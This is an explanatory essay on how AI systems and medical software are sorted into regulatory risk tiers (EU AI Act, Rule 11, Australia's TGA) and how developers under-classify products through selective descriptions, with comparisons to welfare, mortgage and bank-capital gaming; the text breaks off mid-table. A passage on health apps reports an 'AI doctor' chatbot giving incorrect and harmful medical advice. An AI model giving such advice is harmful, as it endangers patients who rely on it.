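# AI-assisted risk tiering of AI systems and its resistance to documentation gaming

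## Risk tiers and documentation gaming explained

A risk tier is a category that determines which obligations apply to an AI system. Lawmakers who use tiers ban a few systems outright, put heavy duties on a larger group, and leave the rest mostly alone. They use tiers because a rule strict enough for software that screens asylum applications would be excessive for a spam filter.

Sorting AI systems into risk tiers requires information, and most of it comes from the developer, the organisation that built the system (EU law calls it the "provider"). The developer describes the system in answers on a form, technical documentation and a statement of what the system is for. Under the EU rules, the developer often also assigns the system's tier, subject to later checks. This is called self-classification.

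Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can now read such descriptions and propose a tier. Software that does this job is a classifier, and it has an obvious weakness, which is that whoever writes the description controls what the classifier sees. Documentation gaming means choosing what to write, omit or emphasise in order to get a lower tier without changing the system. When it works, the result is under-classification: a tier lower than the facts warrant. (Under-classification also happens by accident.)

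### The four tiers of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is usually described as having four risk tiers. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a guide last updated in October 2026, presents them as a pyramid.

| Tier | What falls in it | What follows | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Listed practices, such as social scoring or reading workers' emotions without a medical or safety reason | A ban | 2 February 2025; for the bans added in 2026, 2 December 2026 |
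| High-risk | AI in certain regulated products (Annex I) and certain sensitive uses (Annex III) | Risk management, data checks, technical documentation, human oversight and more | Annex III: 2 December 2027; Annex I: 2 August 2028 |
| Transparency-only | Chatbots, generators of synthetic text, images and sound | Telling people that they face an AI; marking generated content | 2 August 2026; for marking by generators already on the market, 2 December 2026 |
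| Minimal | Everything else | No mandatory requirements for the system | n/a |

The tiers overlap a little. For instance, emotion-reading software outside workplaces and schools is high-risk, and whoever deploys it also has to tell people about it. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) count only three levels in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, because legal scholars have argued that the transparency group is not a distinct level of risk.

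Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone the high-risk duties. Those for Annex III uses had been due on 2 August 2026, and those for regulated products a year later. Legislators postponed them partly because the technical standards were late, but the law firm Paul, Weiss points out that the new dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready. So in December 2026 the developer of a high-risk hiring tool has no duties yet under the high-risk rules, and has a year to work out its tier.

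Gasiola and colleagues point out that obligations scale with the assessed risk, so developers have a reason to seek a lower assessment. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended text, shows what the developer of a high-risk system must do: maintain a risk management system for the product's whole life, test against thresholds fixed in advance, check the training data for bias and gaps, and document this work. Much of this has to happen before the first sale, so it takes time as well as money. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, reports an estimate by the European Commission, the EU's executive, of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. This is a trade-press account, so the figures are reliable only to an order of magnitude. A developer that can claim the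 exemption described below has to write up its reasoning and register the system, but avoids the other obligations.

### Intended purpose

A system can reach the high-risk tier by two routes. One runs through product safety law: the AI is a safety component of a regulated product such as a toy or a medical device, or is itself such a product, and the product needs a conformity assessment by a third party. The other runs through Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas:

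- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and training
- employment
- essential services and benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

A system in one of these areas qualifies only if it also serves a listed use. For employment, these uses include filtering job applications and evaluating candidates.

Whether an AI system serves a use listed in Annex III depends on its intended purpose, which Article 3(12) defines as the use the developer intends, as described in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Code that ranks texts by their similarity to a query might serve a librarian or a recruiter, but only recruitment is a listed use. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system cannot be high-risk by the Annex III route if its intended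 purpose includes no listed use. The developer's description is therefore evidence of the tier and also partly determines it.

The European Commission judges a system's intended purpose from everything the developer publishes, including contracts and usage policies. If a developer markets a system for any task and doesn't consistently limit its uses, the Commission treats it as intended for high-risk uses too, particularly where those uses are feasible and foreseeable. Forbidding hiring uses in the terms of service doesn't help if the developer's own examples promote them.

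Paul, Weiss summarize this as substance over presentation, which slightly overstates it, since brochures and code examples are presentation too. Reading these materials alongside the regulatory filing helps because they are written for buyers, and a developer who plays down the ranking feature in the filing usually still wants buyers to know about it.

Other parts of the Act depend less on stated purpose. One of the bans that took effect on 2 December 2026 covers AI that makes intimate images of real people without their consent. It applies even to developers who did not intend their systems to make such images, if the output is foreseeable and reproducible and their safeguards are inadequate. This makes the ban closer to a capability tier, which depends on what a model can do.

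### The Article 6(3) exemption

Article 6(3) lets a developer take an Annex III system out of the high-risk tier if the system poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. The system needs to meet only one of four conditions, and the developer judges whether it does. The exemption doesn't apply to systems classified as high-risk through the product safety route.

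The account below follows the European Commission's draft guidelines, the most detailed official reading of those conditions. The Act gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to issue guidelines. The Commission published the draft on 19 May, and according to Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, the consultation ran until 23 July and the final text is due by the end of the year. No final version had appeared by early December. The final guidelines won't be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national regulators will presumably start from them.

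Condition (a) is for systems that perform "a narrow procedural task", such as turning free text into structured data, sorting documents into fixed categories or spotting duplicates. Systems that make value judgements don't qualify. Software that files visa papers under "travel itinerary" or "identity documents" meets the condition, but not if it also labels a paper as more or less useful, or gives it a score or a rank.

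Condition (b) covers systems that improve the result of completed human work without changing its conclusion. A tool that flags contradictions in a finished report qualifies, but a tool that checks a decision and returns a substantially different decision does not. The Commission stresses that legislators deliberately wrote "improve" and not "review".

Condition (c) allows software that detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them. The usual example is a system that spots anomalies in a teacher's grading. This condition gives software a larger role than the other conditions do, because its findings may lead a person to change the original decision. But a person must complete the original assessment before the software is used, and there must be a proper human review of its findings before any change. The software must not propose a new assessment.

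Condition (d) covers preparatory tasks, such as indexing, searching and linking, that come before the assessment begins. Whether a task counts as preparatory depends largely on how specific its output is. Retrieving the relevant legal provisions for a benefits officer counts, but recommending what to do with a particular claimant does not.

An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions for exemption. Profiling, a term from EU data protection law, means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something personal about someone, such as their performance at work, health, reliability or behaviour. Simply grouping people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling. The rule can cover systems a developer might not expect, such as the European Commission's example of a tool that looks for inconsistencies in a company's hiring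 decisions and evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics in the process. The tool seems to meet condition (c), but it can't be exempt because it profiles the recruiters.

Adding a person who signs off on each decision does not by itself lower a system's tier, because high-risk systems must have human oversight anyway. Splitting a system into modules that each look procedural does not lower the tier either if their joint output materially influences decisions about individuals, because the combination counts as one system under the Commission's draft.

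### A hiring tool that "organises applications"

A hypothetical hiring tool reads CVs, compares each one with the job advertisement, computes a suitability score, and ranks the applications by score for the recruiter. The recruiter can open any application and makes the final choice. In the filing, the developer describes the product as a tool that "organises applications".

This isn't exactly a lie; a ranked list is organised. But the phrase lands right next to one of the European Commission's exempt examples, a system that recognises and organises the information in CVs and puts it in a database for recruiters to search. The tool itself is much closer to one of the high-risk examples, a system that scores and ranks candidates for recruiters who remain free to override it. (The draft describes the exempt CV organiser as a narrow procedural task and then cites condition (d), which is the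 preparatory one. Probably a slip, but a classifier that works from the draft could repeat it.)

Other phrases pull towards other parts of Article 6(3). Each has a fact behind it that somebody could check.

| Wording in the description | Where it points | What would settle the matter |
|---|---|---|
| "Organises applications" | Condition (a), narrow procedural task | What determines the order of applicants on the recruiter's screen |
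| "Refines the recruiter's shortlist" | Condition (b), improving finished work | Whether a shortlist exists before the tool runs, and whether names on it change |
| "Checks consistency with past hiring" | Condition (c), detecting patterns | Whether the tool runs on closed cases or on live applicants |
| "Prepares files for review" | Condition (d), preparatory task | Whether the output includes a score, label or recommendation about an individual |
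| "Does not profile applicants" | Keeps the exemption available | Whether the tool predicts or judges anything about a person from personal data |
| "A human makes every decision" | No condition, though it sounds reassuring | Nothing to settle: sign-off alone does not lower the tier |

The tool fails condition (a) because scoring suitability is a value judgement, and condition (d) because the score concerns an individual applicant. Predicting from a CV how well someone would do a job also looks very much like profiling, and if it is, the exemption cannot apply however the tool is described.

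Cases without a score are harder to classify. Listing applicants by date of arrival is surely not high-risk, but filtering a database for people with five years' experience might be. The Commission's draft exempts searchable databases, but it treats a sourcing tool as high-risk if recruiters enter criteria such as years of experience and get back a shortlist. A database with a filter falls somewhere between the two, and its classification is unclear from the draft.

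### Error, ambiguity, selection and falsehood

Suppose an examiner suspects that the hiring tool is in too low a tier. The filing could have four quite different explanations, and it can look much the same under each.

It may be an honest error. The person who filled in the form may have used an old specification, written before the engineers added scoring. Or they may have known about the scoring but misunderstood the law, believing, as many people might, that a final human decision is enough to satisfy it.

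The tier may be unclear because the law is ambiguous, as with the filter box. Two competent lawyers will then disagree about the tier even if the description is complete and accurate. Gasiola and colleagues worry that developers will choose whichever interpretation suits them, which they call "risk hacking". In one of their examples, the Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm but provides no method for calculating either. A hiring tool may be unlikely to wrong any one applicant but almost certain to wrong somebody over a year. And if harms that nobody has observed count as having zero probability, developers have an incentive to collect less data.

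How far that worry applies to Article 6(3) is open to dispute. Gasiola and colleagues treat the four conditions as indications of low risk, with no general criteria behind them. The European Commission treats them as an exhaustive list to be read narrowly, without a separate risk assessment. If the Commission is right, there is less room to manipulate risk calculations, and the main question becomes what "narrow" and "preparatory" mean.

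Documentation gaming may involve selective description. For example, a filing for a recruitment tool may truthfully say that the tool organises applications, saves recruiters time and leaves the final choice to them, but omit that it also ranks the applications.

Or it may be a false statement: the filing denies that the tool scores applicants, and it does.

Documentation gaming includes false statements and selective descriptions made to get a lower tier, but not honest errors. Ambiguity is harder to classify. A developer who sets out all the facts and argues for the convenient reading is doing ordinary legal work, and an examiner can argue back. It becomes gaming if the developer also obscures the facts needed to contest that reading.

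The examiner usually can't tell from the text whether a misleading description is careless or deliberate. "Organises applications" could come from a hurried product manager or from a lawyer who chose the words carefully. The tier depends on whether the tool ranks people, so the correction is the same in both cases. Motive matters later, when an authority considers a fine.

### Changing the words and changing the product

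A developer who deletes the scoring feature and lists applicants by date of arrival also ends up in a lower tier, and should, because the rules are supposed to encourage developers to remove risky features. The European Commission gives two examples. Software that drafts a job description from tasks and qualifications a recruiter has already defined should be exempt, but software that comes up with the qualifications itself should be high-risk, because it helps to decide who stands a chance. A developer who hands that choice back to the recruiter has changed the product, so the saving is legitimate.

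Documentation gaming means changing a product's description without changing the product. For example, the description changes from "ranks" applicants to "organises" applicants, but the same customers still see the same applicants in the same order.

Intended purpose makes this less tidy than it sounds, because a developer can lower the tier honestly without touching the code. It can stop selling its text-ranking engine to recruiters, take hiring out of the manual, the brochures and the contracts, and turn away customers who want it for that. Only words and sales practice have changed, but the developer no longer offers the engine for judging applicants, and the Act allows for exactly this. (If a customer then repurposes the engine for hiring anyway, the European Commission notes that the customer can take on the developer's obligations.)

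Partial changes are harder to classify. For example, a developer might turn scoring off by default but leave a setting that turns it back on. Whether that counts as a different product probably depends on who can change the setting and whether the sales team tells them how.

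## Under-classification of medical devices

The EU was sorting medical devices into risk classes long before it regulated AI. A device's class, like an AI system's tier, depends largely on the purpose stated by its developer, which device law calls the "manufacturer". Many of the products whose classification is disputed are themselves AI systems.

### Class I and Rule 11

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, has four classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. As Niemiec explains in *Will the EU Medical Device Regulation help to improve the safety* (2022), the developer of a Class I device can generally declare for itself that the device meets the legal requirements. Devices in higher classes must be checked before they go on sale by a notified body, a private company designated by national authorities. Class I developers still have to evaluate their product clinically,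 but nobody outside the company has to look at the evidence before launch.

Certification by a notified body takes 13 to 18 months, twice as long as it used to, according to a trade association figure cited in *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745 on Software* (Svempe, 2024), a review of 34 papers. In May 2024, the whole market had 46 notified bodies.

Under the directive that came before the Regulation, a lot of software sat in Class I. The Regulation gave software its own classification rule, Rule 11, which Niemiec quotes in full. In outline:

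| What the software is for | Class |
|---|---|
| Giving information used in decisions about diagnosis or treatment | IIa |
| The same, where a decision may cause serious deterioration of health or a surgical intervention | IIb |
| The same, where a decision may cause death or irreversible deterioration | III |
| Monitoring physiological processes | IIa |
| Monitoring vital signs whose variation could mean immediate danger | IIb |
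| All other software | I |

The first row is the broadest, since most software that counts as a medical device gives somebody information for a decision. Niemiec expected most AI devices to fall into Class IIa or IIb, and Svempe describes Class I software as the exception. The class depends on how much the information contributes to the decision and how serious the patient's condition is, regardless of the technology. The developer's stated use determines both.

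The device class also feeds into the AI Act, because the product route to the high-risk tier depends on a third-party assessment, as Khan and Saeed point out in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (2026). So a description that gets a product from Class IIa down to Class I avoids the notified body and also closes the product route into the AI Act's high-risk tier. (The second saving may shrink, because the 2026 amendments let the European Commission limit some AI Act duties where device law already gives equivalent protection.)

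### Australia's automatic listings

Australia once relied almost entirely on self-classification for Class I devices. Unless a device is exempt, it must be in the Australian Register of Therapeutic Goods, run by the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), before anyone can supply it. Until late 2020, the company applying to list a Class I device declared that it complied, and a computer generated the decision. The company had to hold the manufacturer's declaration of conformity, but only had to produce it if the TGA asked.

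The TGA's *Impact of amendments to the application process for inclusion of Class I* reports that some devices were registered at a lower class than they should have been because of incorrect or incomplete forms. The TGA had already started charging an application fee in July 2018 to pay for reviews of Class I entries, and it planned to remove product types that didn't meet the requirements. It gives no figures for the misclassified devices or the removals. The episode is therefore good evidence that automatic listing lets misclassified devices through, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

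The new process began on 1 October 2020 for Class I devices that are not sterile and do not measure anything, and that December for the lowest class of laboratory tests. Applicants now submit the declaration of conformity with the form. The TGA assesses the application and, if satisfied, lists the device within four business days. Otherwise, it selects the application for an audit. Grounds for an audit include signs that the product is in the wrong class, that it isn't a medical device, or that the information is incomplete.

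This seems to have placed little burden on the industry. In a TGA survey with 52 responses, mostly from companies and their consultants, the majority found the process easy, and 56% had their outcome in under five working days. But the survey can't show how many misclassified devices the new check catches, and officials can catch only so much from an application form in four days. They can spot a stated purpose that doesn't fit Class I, but they will probably still miss a misclassified device if its form is internally consistent and omits the feature that would put it in a higher class.

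### AI scribes

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and writes the doctor's notes. According to the TGA's *Clarifying and strengthening the regulation of Medical Device Software including Artificial Intelligence* (July 2025), developers claimed that scribes were not medical devices because their intended purpose was to summarise clinical notes, but users reported that scribes frequently proposed diagnoses or treatments beyond those the clinician had identified. The TGA wrote that if the users were right, the products met the definition of a medical device and their suppliers were potentially breaking the law.

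The legal line is clearer than most. In *Software and AI compliance and reforms*, a TGA presentation, Harradine (2026) treats software as a medical device if it produces diagnoses, treatment recommendations or prognoses that nobody stated or discussed in the consultation, but not if it only transcribes, tidies grammar or writes summaries for the clinician's review. An examiner could check this in an afternoon by comparing a recording with the resulting note, whereas the AI Act's "narrow procedural task" is harder to verify.

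The TGA spent the next year talking to suppliers. In August 2026, its head of product quality, Tracey Duffy, announced compliance action at a Sydney conference against organisations whose scribes operated as medical devices without approval. The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (2026) reports that Duffy also complained of "scope creep" and a lack of controls for monitoring the products in use.

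The results came out in October. According to Information Age's *AI medical scribes could face Australian regulatory hurdle* (2026), the TGA identified about 100 suppliers, sent them a voluntary survey, got 40 responses, and examined the 12 most widely used products. It concluded that eight had functions likely to meet the definition of a medical device, two needed more information, and two were unlikely to be devices.

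Two-thirds is a high share, but it describes the market leaders and can't be applied to the other 88 or so suppliers. Popular scribes may have more features than obscure ones, and obscure suppliers may have less legal support. A scribe that is likely a device is also not necessarily on sale unlawfully. Some clinical decision support software is exempt from listing, though still regulated, if it doesn't analyse information from another medical device and it shows how it arrived at a recommendation. Yesil (2026), in *AI Scribes Facing Strict Medical Device Rules*, states that none of the suppliers had registered and that they relied on disclaimers. This is weak evidence because it comes from a doctor's short blog post, but it is consistent with what Duffy said in August.

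It is unclear how much of this was deliberate. The TGA's published outcome says that many of the products started out as tools for transcription and paperwork, and that some suppliers may not have considered device rules before. The 2025 report was harsher about software developers in general. It described some as unwilling to engage with regulation, and said they argued that healthcare providers should validate the outputs while they themselves restricted access to information about the data behind the product. Government documents quoted in newsGP's *Little oversight officials air AI scribe worries* add that some scribes are marketed as not being medical devices, but the officials call this anecdotal.

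Arguments about honesty should pay more attention to scope creep, where a product gains functions that its description doesn't mention. For example, a developer might accurately write in 2023 that a product "summarises consultations". If an engineer adds suggested diagnoses two years later and nobody updates the description, the product is in the wrong tier even though no one has lied. Harradine advises developers to watch continuously for functions that may turn the product into a device. This is sensible, but it leaves the job to the party least eager to find them.

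### Health apps without approval

An AI scribe that its developer treats as an administrative tool has no device class, rather than one that is too low. "Not a medical device" works as the lowest tier for medical software, and a regulator who audits only the device register will never see the products in that tier.

Freyer, Wrona and colleagues (2024), in *The regulatory status of health apps that employ gamification*, looked for such products in the app stores. In July 2023 they collected the top 50 free and top 50 paid apps in the "Medical" and "Health & Fitness" categories of the Apple and Google stores, in the five most populous EU countries. That gave 1,674 entries, or 863 apps after removing duplicates and a few dead links. Of these, 328 were health apps in the relevant sense, and 77 of those used game elements such as points or badges. Freyer and colleagues dropped eight that were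 only interfaces for sensors or other hardware. A panel of regulatory experts then judged the remaining 69, with four votes on each app's class:

| The panel's judgement | Apps |
|---|---|
| Not a medical device | 32 |
| Possibly a medical device, no approval | 10 |
| Medical device, no approval | 20 |
| Approved, in the right class | 6 |
| Approved, but in a class that is too low under the current rules | 1 |

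In total, 31 apps (45%) were non-compliant or potentially non-compliant. Excluding the ten doubtful cases, 21 of the 27 apps that the panel considered devices had a problem. Twenty of these had never entered the regulatory system. The other was an approved device in too low a class, but its developer may have done nothing wrong, because the app got its Class I status under the old directive and older devices have a transition period.

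The experts did not agree very well. Freyer and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.40 on whether an app was a medical device and 0.33 on its risk class. For four apps, the votes ranged from "not a device" to Class IIb. The individual verdicts are therefore uncertain, and a different panel could change the total of 31 by a fair amount. This disagreement also affects any test that scores a classifier against an expert's reference tier, because some of the classifier's apparent errors will be answers that another expert would have given.

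Some cases are clear enough to judge without a panel. One app offered a GPT-4 chatbot called "AI doctor", with a disclaimer that the app was for general health information. The name and the disclaimer can't both honestly describe the product's purpose. When the researchers tested the chatbot, it gave incorrect and harmful advice.

Svempe suggests that smaller companies might position their products as health and wellness tools to stay outside device law. The law leaves room for this because the Court of Justice of the EU held in Brain Products that a product not intended for medical purposes doesn't need device certification. The AI Act's intended-purpose rule is a newer version of the same rule and has the same weakness. For example, a company can sell a sleep app as a relaxation aid even if the app tells users they probably have apnoea.

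Svempe describes this as something companies might do and doesn't count how many have done it. In the app study, the panel considered ten apps listed under "Health & Fitness" to be devices or possible devices, and none had approval. Under "Medical", it considered 27 to be devices or possible devices, and seven had approval. The difference may mean that some developers choose "Health & Fitness" to avoid regulation, but six of the ten apps were only possible devices, and a developer who honestly considers a step counter a fitness product would also list it there.

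Australia excludes some digital mental health tools from device regulation, subject to conditions. Harradine reports that only a few tools meet all the conditions, but stakeholders still believe the exclusion covers all digital mental health tools.

### Diagnostic tests in the wrong class

Laboratory and other diagnostic tests have their own EU regulation, the IVDR, which sorts them into classes from A (lowest risk) to D. The notified body DNV reported in December 2025 that it was increasingly seeing tests submitted as Class B that belonged in Class C. DNV's *IVDR classification* gives specific reasons for the under-classification but no counts.

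Several rules depend on whether a wrong result could lead to a "life-threatening situation", but the regulation doesn't define the phrase. A wrong result that is harmless for most people may be dangerous for someone with a weak immune system. Manufacturers also write their intended purpose too narrowly. DNV's example is "The device measures clotting factor XII", which is accurate but doesn't help classify the device. The statement has to say which patients the test is for and what doctors will do with the result, because a false negative that may matter little in a healthy population could be fatal for a patient with a bleeding disorder. DNV adds that manufacturers often assume that controls, the samples used to check that a test works, are automatically Class B.

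DNV considers misclassification "rarely intentional". DNV is not neutral, since manufacturers pay for its services and the article invites them to get in touch. It also sees files only from companies that apply, so it doesn't see those of companies that have decided to avoid notified bodies.

Still, there is good reason to believe DNV about these particular tests. Class B tests also go through a notified body, so claiming Class B doesn't avoid outside scrutiny. DNV also warns that an older test in the wrong class could miss its application deadline and have to leave the market after May 2026 until it is certified. A manufacturer gaming the system would presumably choose a class boundary where it had more to gain.

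### The case against Rule 11

Manufacturers complain instead that Rule 11 puts harmless software in too high a class. If they're right, part of what looks like under-classification comes from the rule overstating the risk.

The wording of Rule 11 leaves room to argue for a lower class. The rule grades software by how severe the consequences of a decision could be, without explicitly accounting for how likely they are. Under a literal reading, an app that tells people with hay fever when to take a tablet gives information for a treatment decision and belongs in Class IIa, alongside far more consequential products. Freyer and colleagues note that some experts doubt whether any health app can be in Class I, and that some national authorities refuse to register apps in that class while others accept them. An app that is described honestly can therefore be accepted as Class I in one member state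 and refused in another.

In one industry survey that Svempe cites, 44% of respondents expected the Regulation to add costs of 5% of annual turnover. A trade association reported in 2022 that between 15% and 30% of small and medium-sized companies had no access to a notified body designated under the new rules. Products may disappear from the market or launch in the United States first, and patients who go without a useful device are also harmed. Freyer and colleagues, who do not take the industry's side, concede that there is no definitive evidence of widespread harm to patients from malfunctioning medical software.

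Svempe set out to review obstacles, so I would expect the paper to report them, and Svempe acknowledges that it leaves out the effect on patient safety. Much of the evidence comes from surveys of the companies that bear the costs. But Svempe also cites a 2016 study in which devices approved first in the EU, under the older and looser rules, had more safety problems and recalls. In the app study, only nine of the 69 apps presented peer-reviewed evidence that they worked, and those nine included all seven approved apps. This suggests that approval is more than paperwork, though it doesn't prove that notified bodies improve products, since companies with good evidence may just be more willing to apply.

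Other regulators classify software differently. Australia treats software that predicts disease or gives a prognosis as low-risk and requires no third-party assessment. Its regulator, the TGA, decided in 2025 to keep that classification for now, although some of those it consulted thought it might no longer be appropriate. In the United States, an expert reviewed the 63 gamified apps that were also on sale there and judged 51 to be medical devices, a larger share than in the EU, but found only seven without a required approval. Most would have been in the lowest class, where developers can often rely on self-declared exemptions.

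An overly broad classification rule makes honest mistakes more common, because developers of trivial products don't imagine that it applies to them. It also increases the incentive to under-classify deliberately. Svempe notes that developers can also legitimately cut features to keep a product in a lower class, but considers the lost features a drawback.

### Do the errors lean downward?

Nearly every error in these cases is a product placed in too low a class, but much of this pattern comes from where people looked. The TGA looked for unapproved scribes, which can't be over-classified. The same is true of 62 of the 69 apps, which were also unapproved. Only the seven approved apps could have been over-classified. The panel found that none were, but seven is a tiny sample. DNV can see errors in both directions but chose to write about only one.

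Classification can still be expected to lean toward lower classes, and only partly because of motive. Under Rule 11, software starts in a lower class and moves up when certain facts are present, such as a risk of death or a role in treatment. A fact missing from the description therefore tends to lower the class, whether a lawyer removed it or an engineer forgot it. The clotting-factor test is an example. Scope creep has the same effect, since new features usually make a product do more while the old description stays unchanged. A process that assumes unstated facts are false will under-classify devices even if every developer is honest.

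One way to detect motive is to check whether errors are more common where developers gain more from them. The app study allows a crude test. A developer whose app belongs in Class I can declare conformity without a notified body, so it gains less from staying outside the system than one whose app belongs in Class IIa or above. The totals in Freyer and colleagues imply that 23 of the 27 apps in the higher classes had no approval, compared with seven of the ten in Class I. The difference fits these incentives but is small enough to be due to chance. The seven Class I apps may be more striking, because their developers skipped a step they could have done themselves, which ignorance of the rules explains better than avoidance does.

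Seven of 63 apps lacked a required approval in the US, compared with 31 of 69 in the EU. These were largely the same apps with the same descriptions, and fewer broke the US rules mainly because those rules required less of them. The difference therefore doesn't show that developers comply when compliance is easy.

For the scribes, the TGA thinks it likely that regulatory time and costs look disproportionate to developers, and it mentions a common belief that software with a human in the loop carries no meaningful risk. The first would be a motive and the second an error. The head of Australia's Medical Software Industry Association took a relaxed view of the cost: in The Medical Republic's *Vendors want AI scribe clarity, welcome TGA review*, Emma Hossack described a listing in the register as "not especially onerous". If so, suppliers had less to gain from staying out, and confusion becomes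 a more plausible explanation. (An industry representative who hopes to keep the rules light has reasons to sound relaxed, of course.)

Proof of intent usually comes from inside a company, as it has in banking and aviation, but Freyer's panel saw only public materials. I think that confusion and neglect explain a large part of the under-classification of medical devices, that incentives probably explain some of it, and that nobody has the data to say how much. A developer's behavior after a regulator has explained the rules is better evidence of intent than the original mistake. Harradine reports that many software devices remain non-compliant despite longer transition periods and education, which makes ignorance a weaker excuse than it was in 2021.

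The eight scribes could provide a clearer case of documentation gaming. Their suppliers can now seek approval, remove the functions that make the product a device, or keep those functions and write a better disclaimer. The last option would be documentation gaming. Duffy expects that action could follow within the year.

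## How reported information was gamed in welfare, banking and aviation

Evidence of how incentives distort reports is better outside medical devices, because researchers and prosecutors could check the reports against other information, such as later defaults or internal messages. None of the four cases below involves an AI system, but in each one a report set a category or a risk score, and somebody stood to gain from a particular answer.

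### Bunching at a poverty cutoff

In the 1990s Colombia began using a poverty score to decide who got certain welfare benefits. Municipal staff went door to door with a questionnaire about the home, family, schooling and income, and a computer program turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families scoring 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance. The survey, called the Census of the Poor, ran from 1994 to 2003.

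The central government supplied the questionnaire and the program, but each municipality processed its own answers. Local politicians had a reason to interfere, because families who got health insurance might vote for the party that got it for them. (Mayors couldn't serve two terms in a row, but their parties wanted to keep the office and many mayors ran for something else later.)

*Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) examined the records of about 18 million urban residents of Colombia. In the early years, many Colombians thought an interview was enough to qualify for social programs, and the number of interviews jumped before mayoral elections. Some time after July 1997, the central government explained the scoring formula to municipal administrators in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998 on, far more people scored just below the cutoff than just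 above it. The gap kept growing until 2003, while the election-time jumps disappeared.

Poverty doesn't change abruptly between scores of 47 and 48, so a sharp drop in the number of interviews there is suspicious. To measure the drop, Camacho and Conover took the share of a municipality's interviews in the three points below the cutoff, subtracted the share in the three points above, and divided by three. Data that hasn't been manipulated should give a value close to zero. If 12% of interviews fell just below the cutoff and 6% just above, the measure would be 0.02.

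Camacho and Conover considered several explanations for the drop other than manipulation. They simulated the formula's roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers and found no jump at 47, which suggests the drop didn't arise because the formula produces some scores more often than others. Colombia's 1999 recession could have made more people poor, but a general rise in poverty would shift the whole curve rather than create a sharp drop at the cutoff. Household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, scored with the same formula, gave a smooth curve there. Municipalities also do not seem to have shifted their interviews to poorer neighbourhoods over time.

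Most of the falsification was in the recorded answers. When Camacho and Conover recalculated scores from those answers, the results usually matched the recorded scores, so an auditor who checked only the arithmetic would have found little wrong. Some of the fraud was cruder. Four municipalities recorded whole-number scores that the formula could not produce. In another, officials had supposedly interviewed about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day. All of them had a score of 31, the same schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor and data-entry clerk.

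A search for near-identical answers found about 415,000 suspicious records, 97% of them below the cutoff. In the 1993 household survey, only about half of the respondents were below it. Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that three million people in total had altered scores, equal to a third of the people who should have qualified. The cost was about 7% of the health and social security budget.

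So the search for copied answers may have found only a small part of the problem. The shape of the distribution gives a better idea of the scale, but it can't show which records are false, because a family with a score of 46 may really be poor.

Close elections made the bunching worse in the six months before a vote but not in the comparison periods, as we would expect if politicians were behind it. This test resembles checking whether health apps lack approval more often when approval costs more, but it uses far more data. Families may have cheated too, and Camacho and Conover mention stories of people hiding possessions or borrowing each other's children for the interview. But families acting alone are unlikely to have produced 45,000 matching questionnaires.

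Colombia started a second census in 2003, with new questions and a secret formula. Camacho and Conover cite research that found individuals manipulated that census too.

### Mortgages that looked alike on paper

Unlike the altered records in Colombia, the information reported by American subprime mortgage lenders, which served borrowers with weak credit, could be entirely true and still mislead the people who relied on it.

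A lender that keeps a mortgage loses money if the borrower stops paying, so it has reason to check more than the credit score, such as whether the borrower's job is likely to last. A lender that sells the mortgage to investors passes on most of that risk. Investors see only a standard list of characteristics, so the lender gains little by checking anything else.

In *The failure of models that predict failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) studied subprime mortgages that lenders issued between 1997 and 2006 and sold to investors. As such sales became more common, lenders had a growing incentive to make loans that looked good on the characteristics reported to investors, even when unreported ones suggested a worse borrower. Lenders came to set interest rates on the reported characteristics alone. A borrower in 2006 was therefore more likely to have an unrecorded problem than a borrower with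 the same credit score in 1998.

Rajan and colleagues fitted a statistical model to loans from years when lenders sold fewer of their loans, then used it to predict defaults on later loans. The model predicted fewer defaults than occurred, particularly among borrowers for whom the unreported information mattered most.

It is hard to say how much of the shortfall came from the lenders' incentives, because house prices also fell, and that alone would have caused a model from the good years to miss many defaults. The errors were concentrated among certain borrowers, which supports the incentive explanation but does not prove it, because the same borrowers may also suffer most in a housing slump.

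A language model that assigns risk tiers could fail in the same way. Suppose its designers test it on product descriptions from 2024, when few developers were thinking about tiers. In those descriptions, "organises applications" may usually have meant a searchable database. Once developers learn that the phrase helps them get a lower tier, more of the products described that way will also rank people. The classifier becomes less accurate although nobody has changed it, and each description may still be literally true.

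### Bank estimates that erred in one direction

Banks must fund part of their lending with their owners' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers don't repay. Most banks would rather hold less of it. Before 2007, international rules sorted loans into a few broad groups with a fixed requirement for each. The Basel II agreement then let banks use their own models. The most important number in these models is the probability that a borrower will default within a year, and a lower probability means a lower capital requirement.

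This resembles self-classification, but with more supervision than most AI developers will face. Supervisors had to approve each model before a bank could use it, and the bank had to check it against actual defaults every year.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studied the 45 German banks that took up this option. Supervisors approved the models gradually, so the banks moved their loans to the new rules one portfolio at a time. For several years, a bank reported default probabilities both for loans where the estimate set its capital requirement and for loans where it did not yet do so.

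| | Estimate sets the capital requirement | Estimate doesn't count yet |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated probability of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
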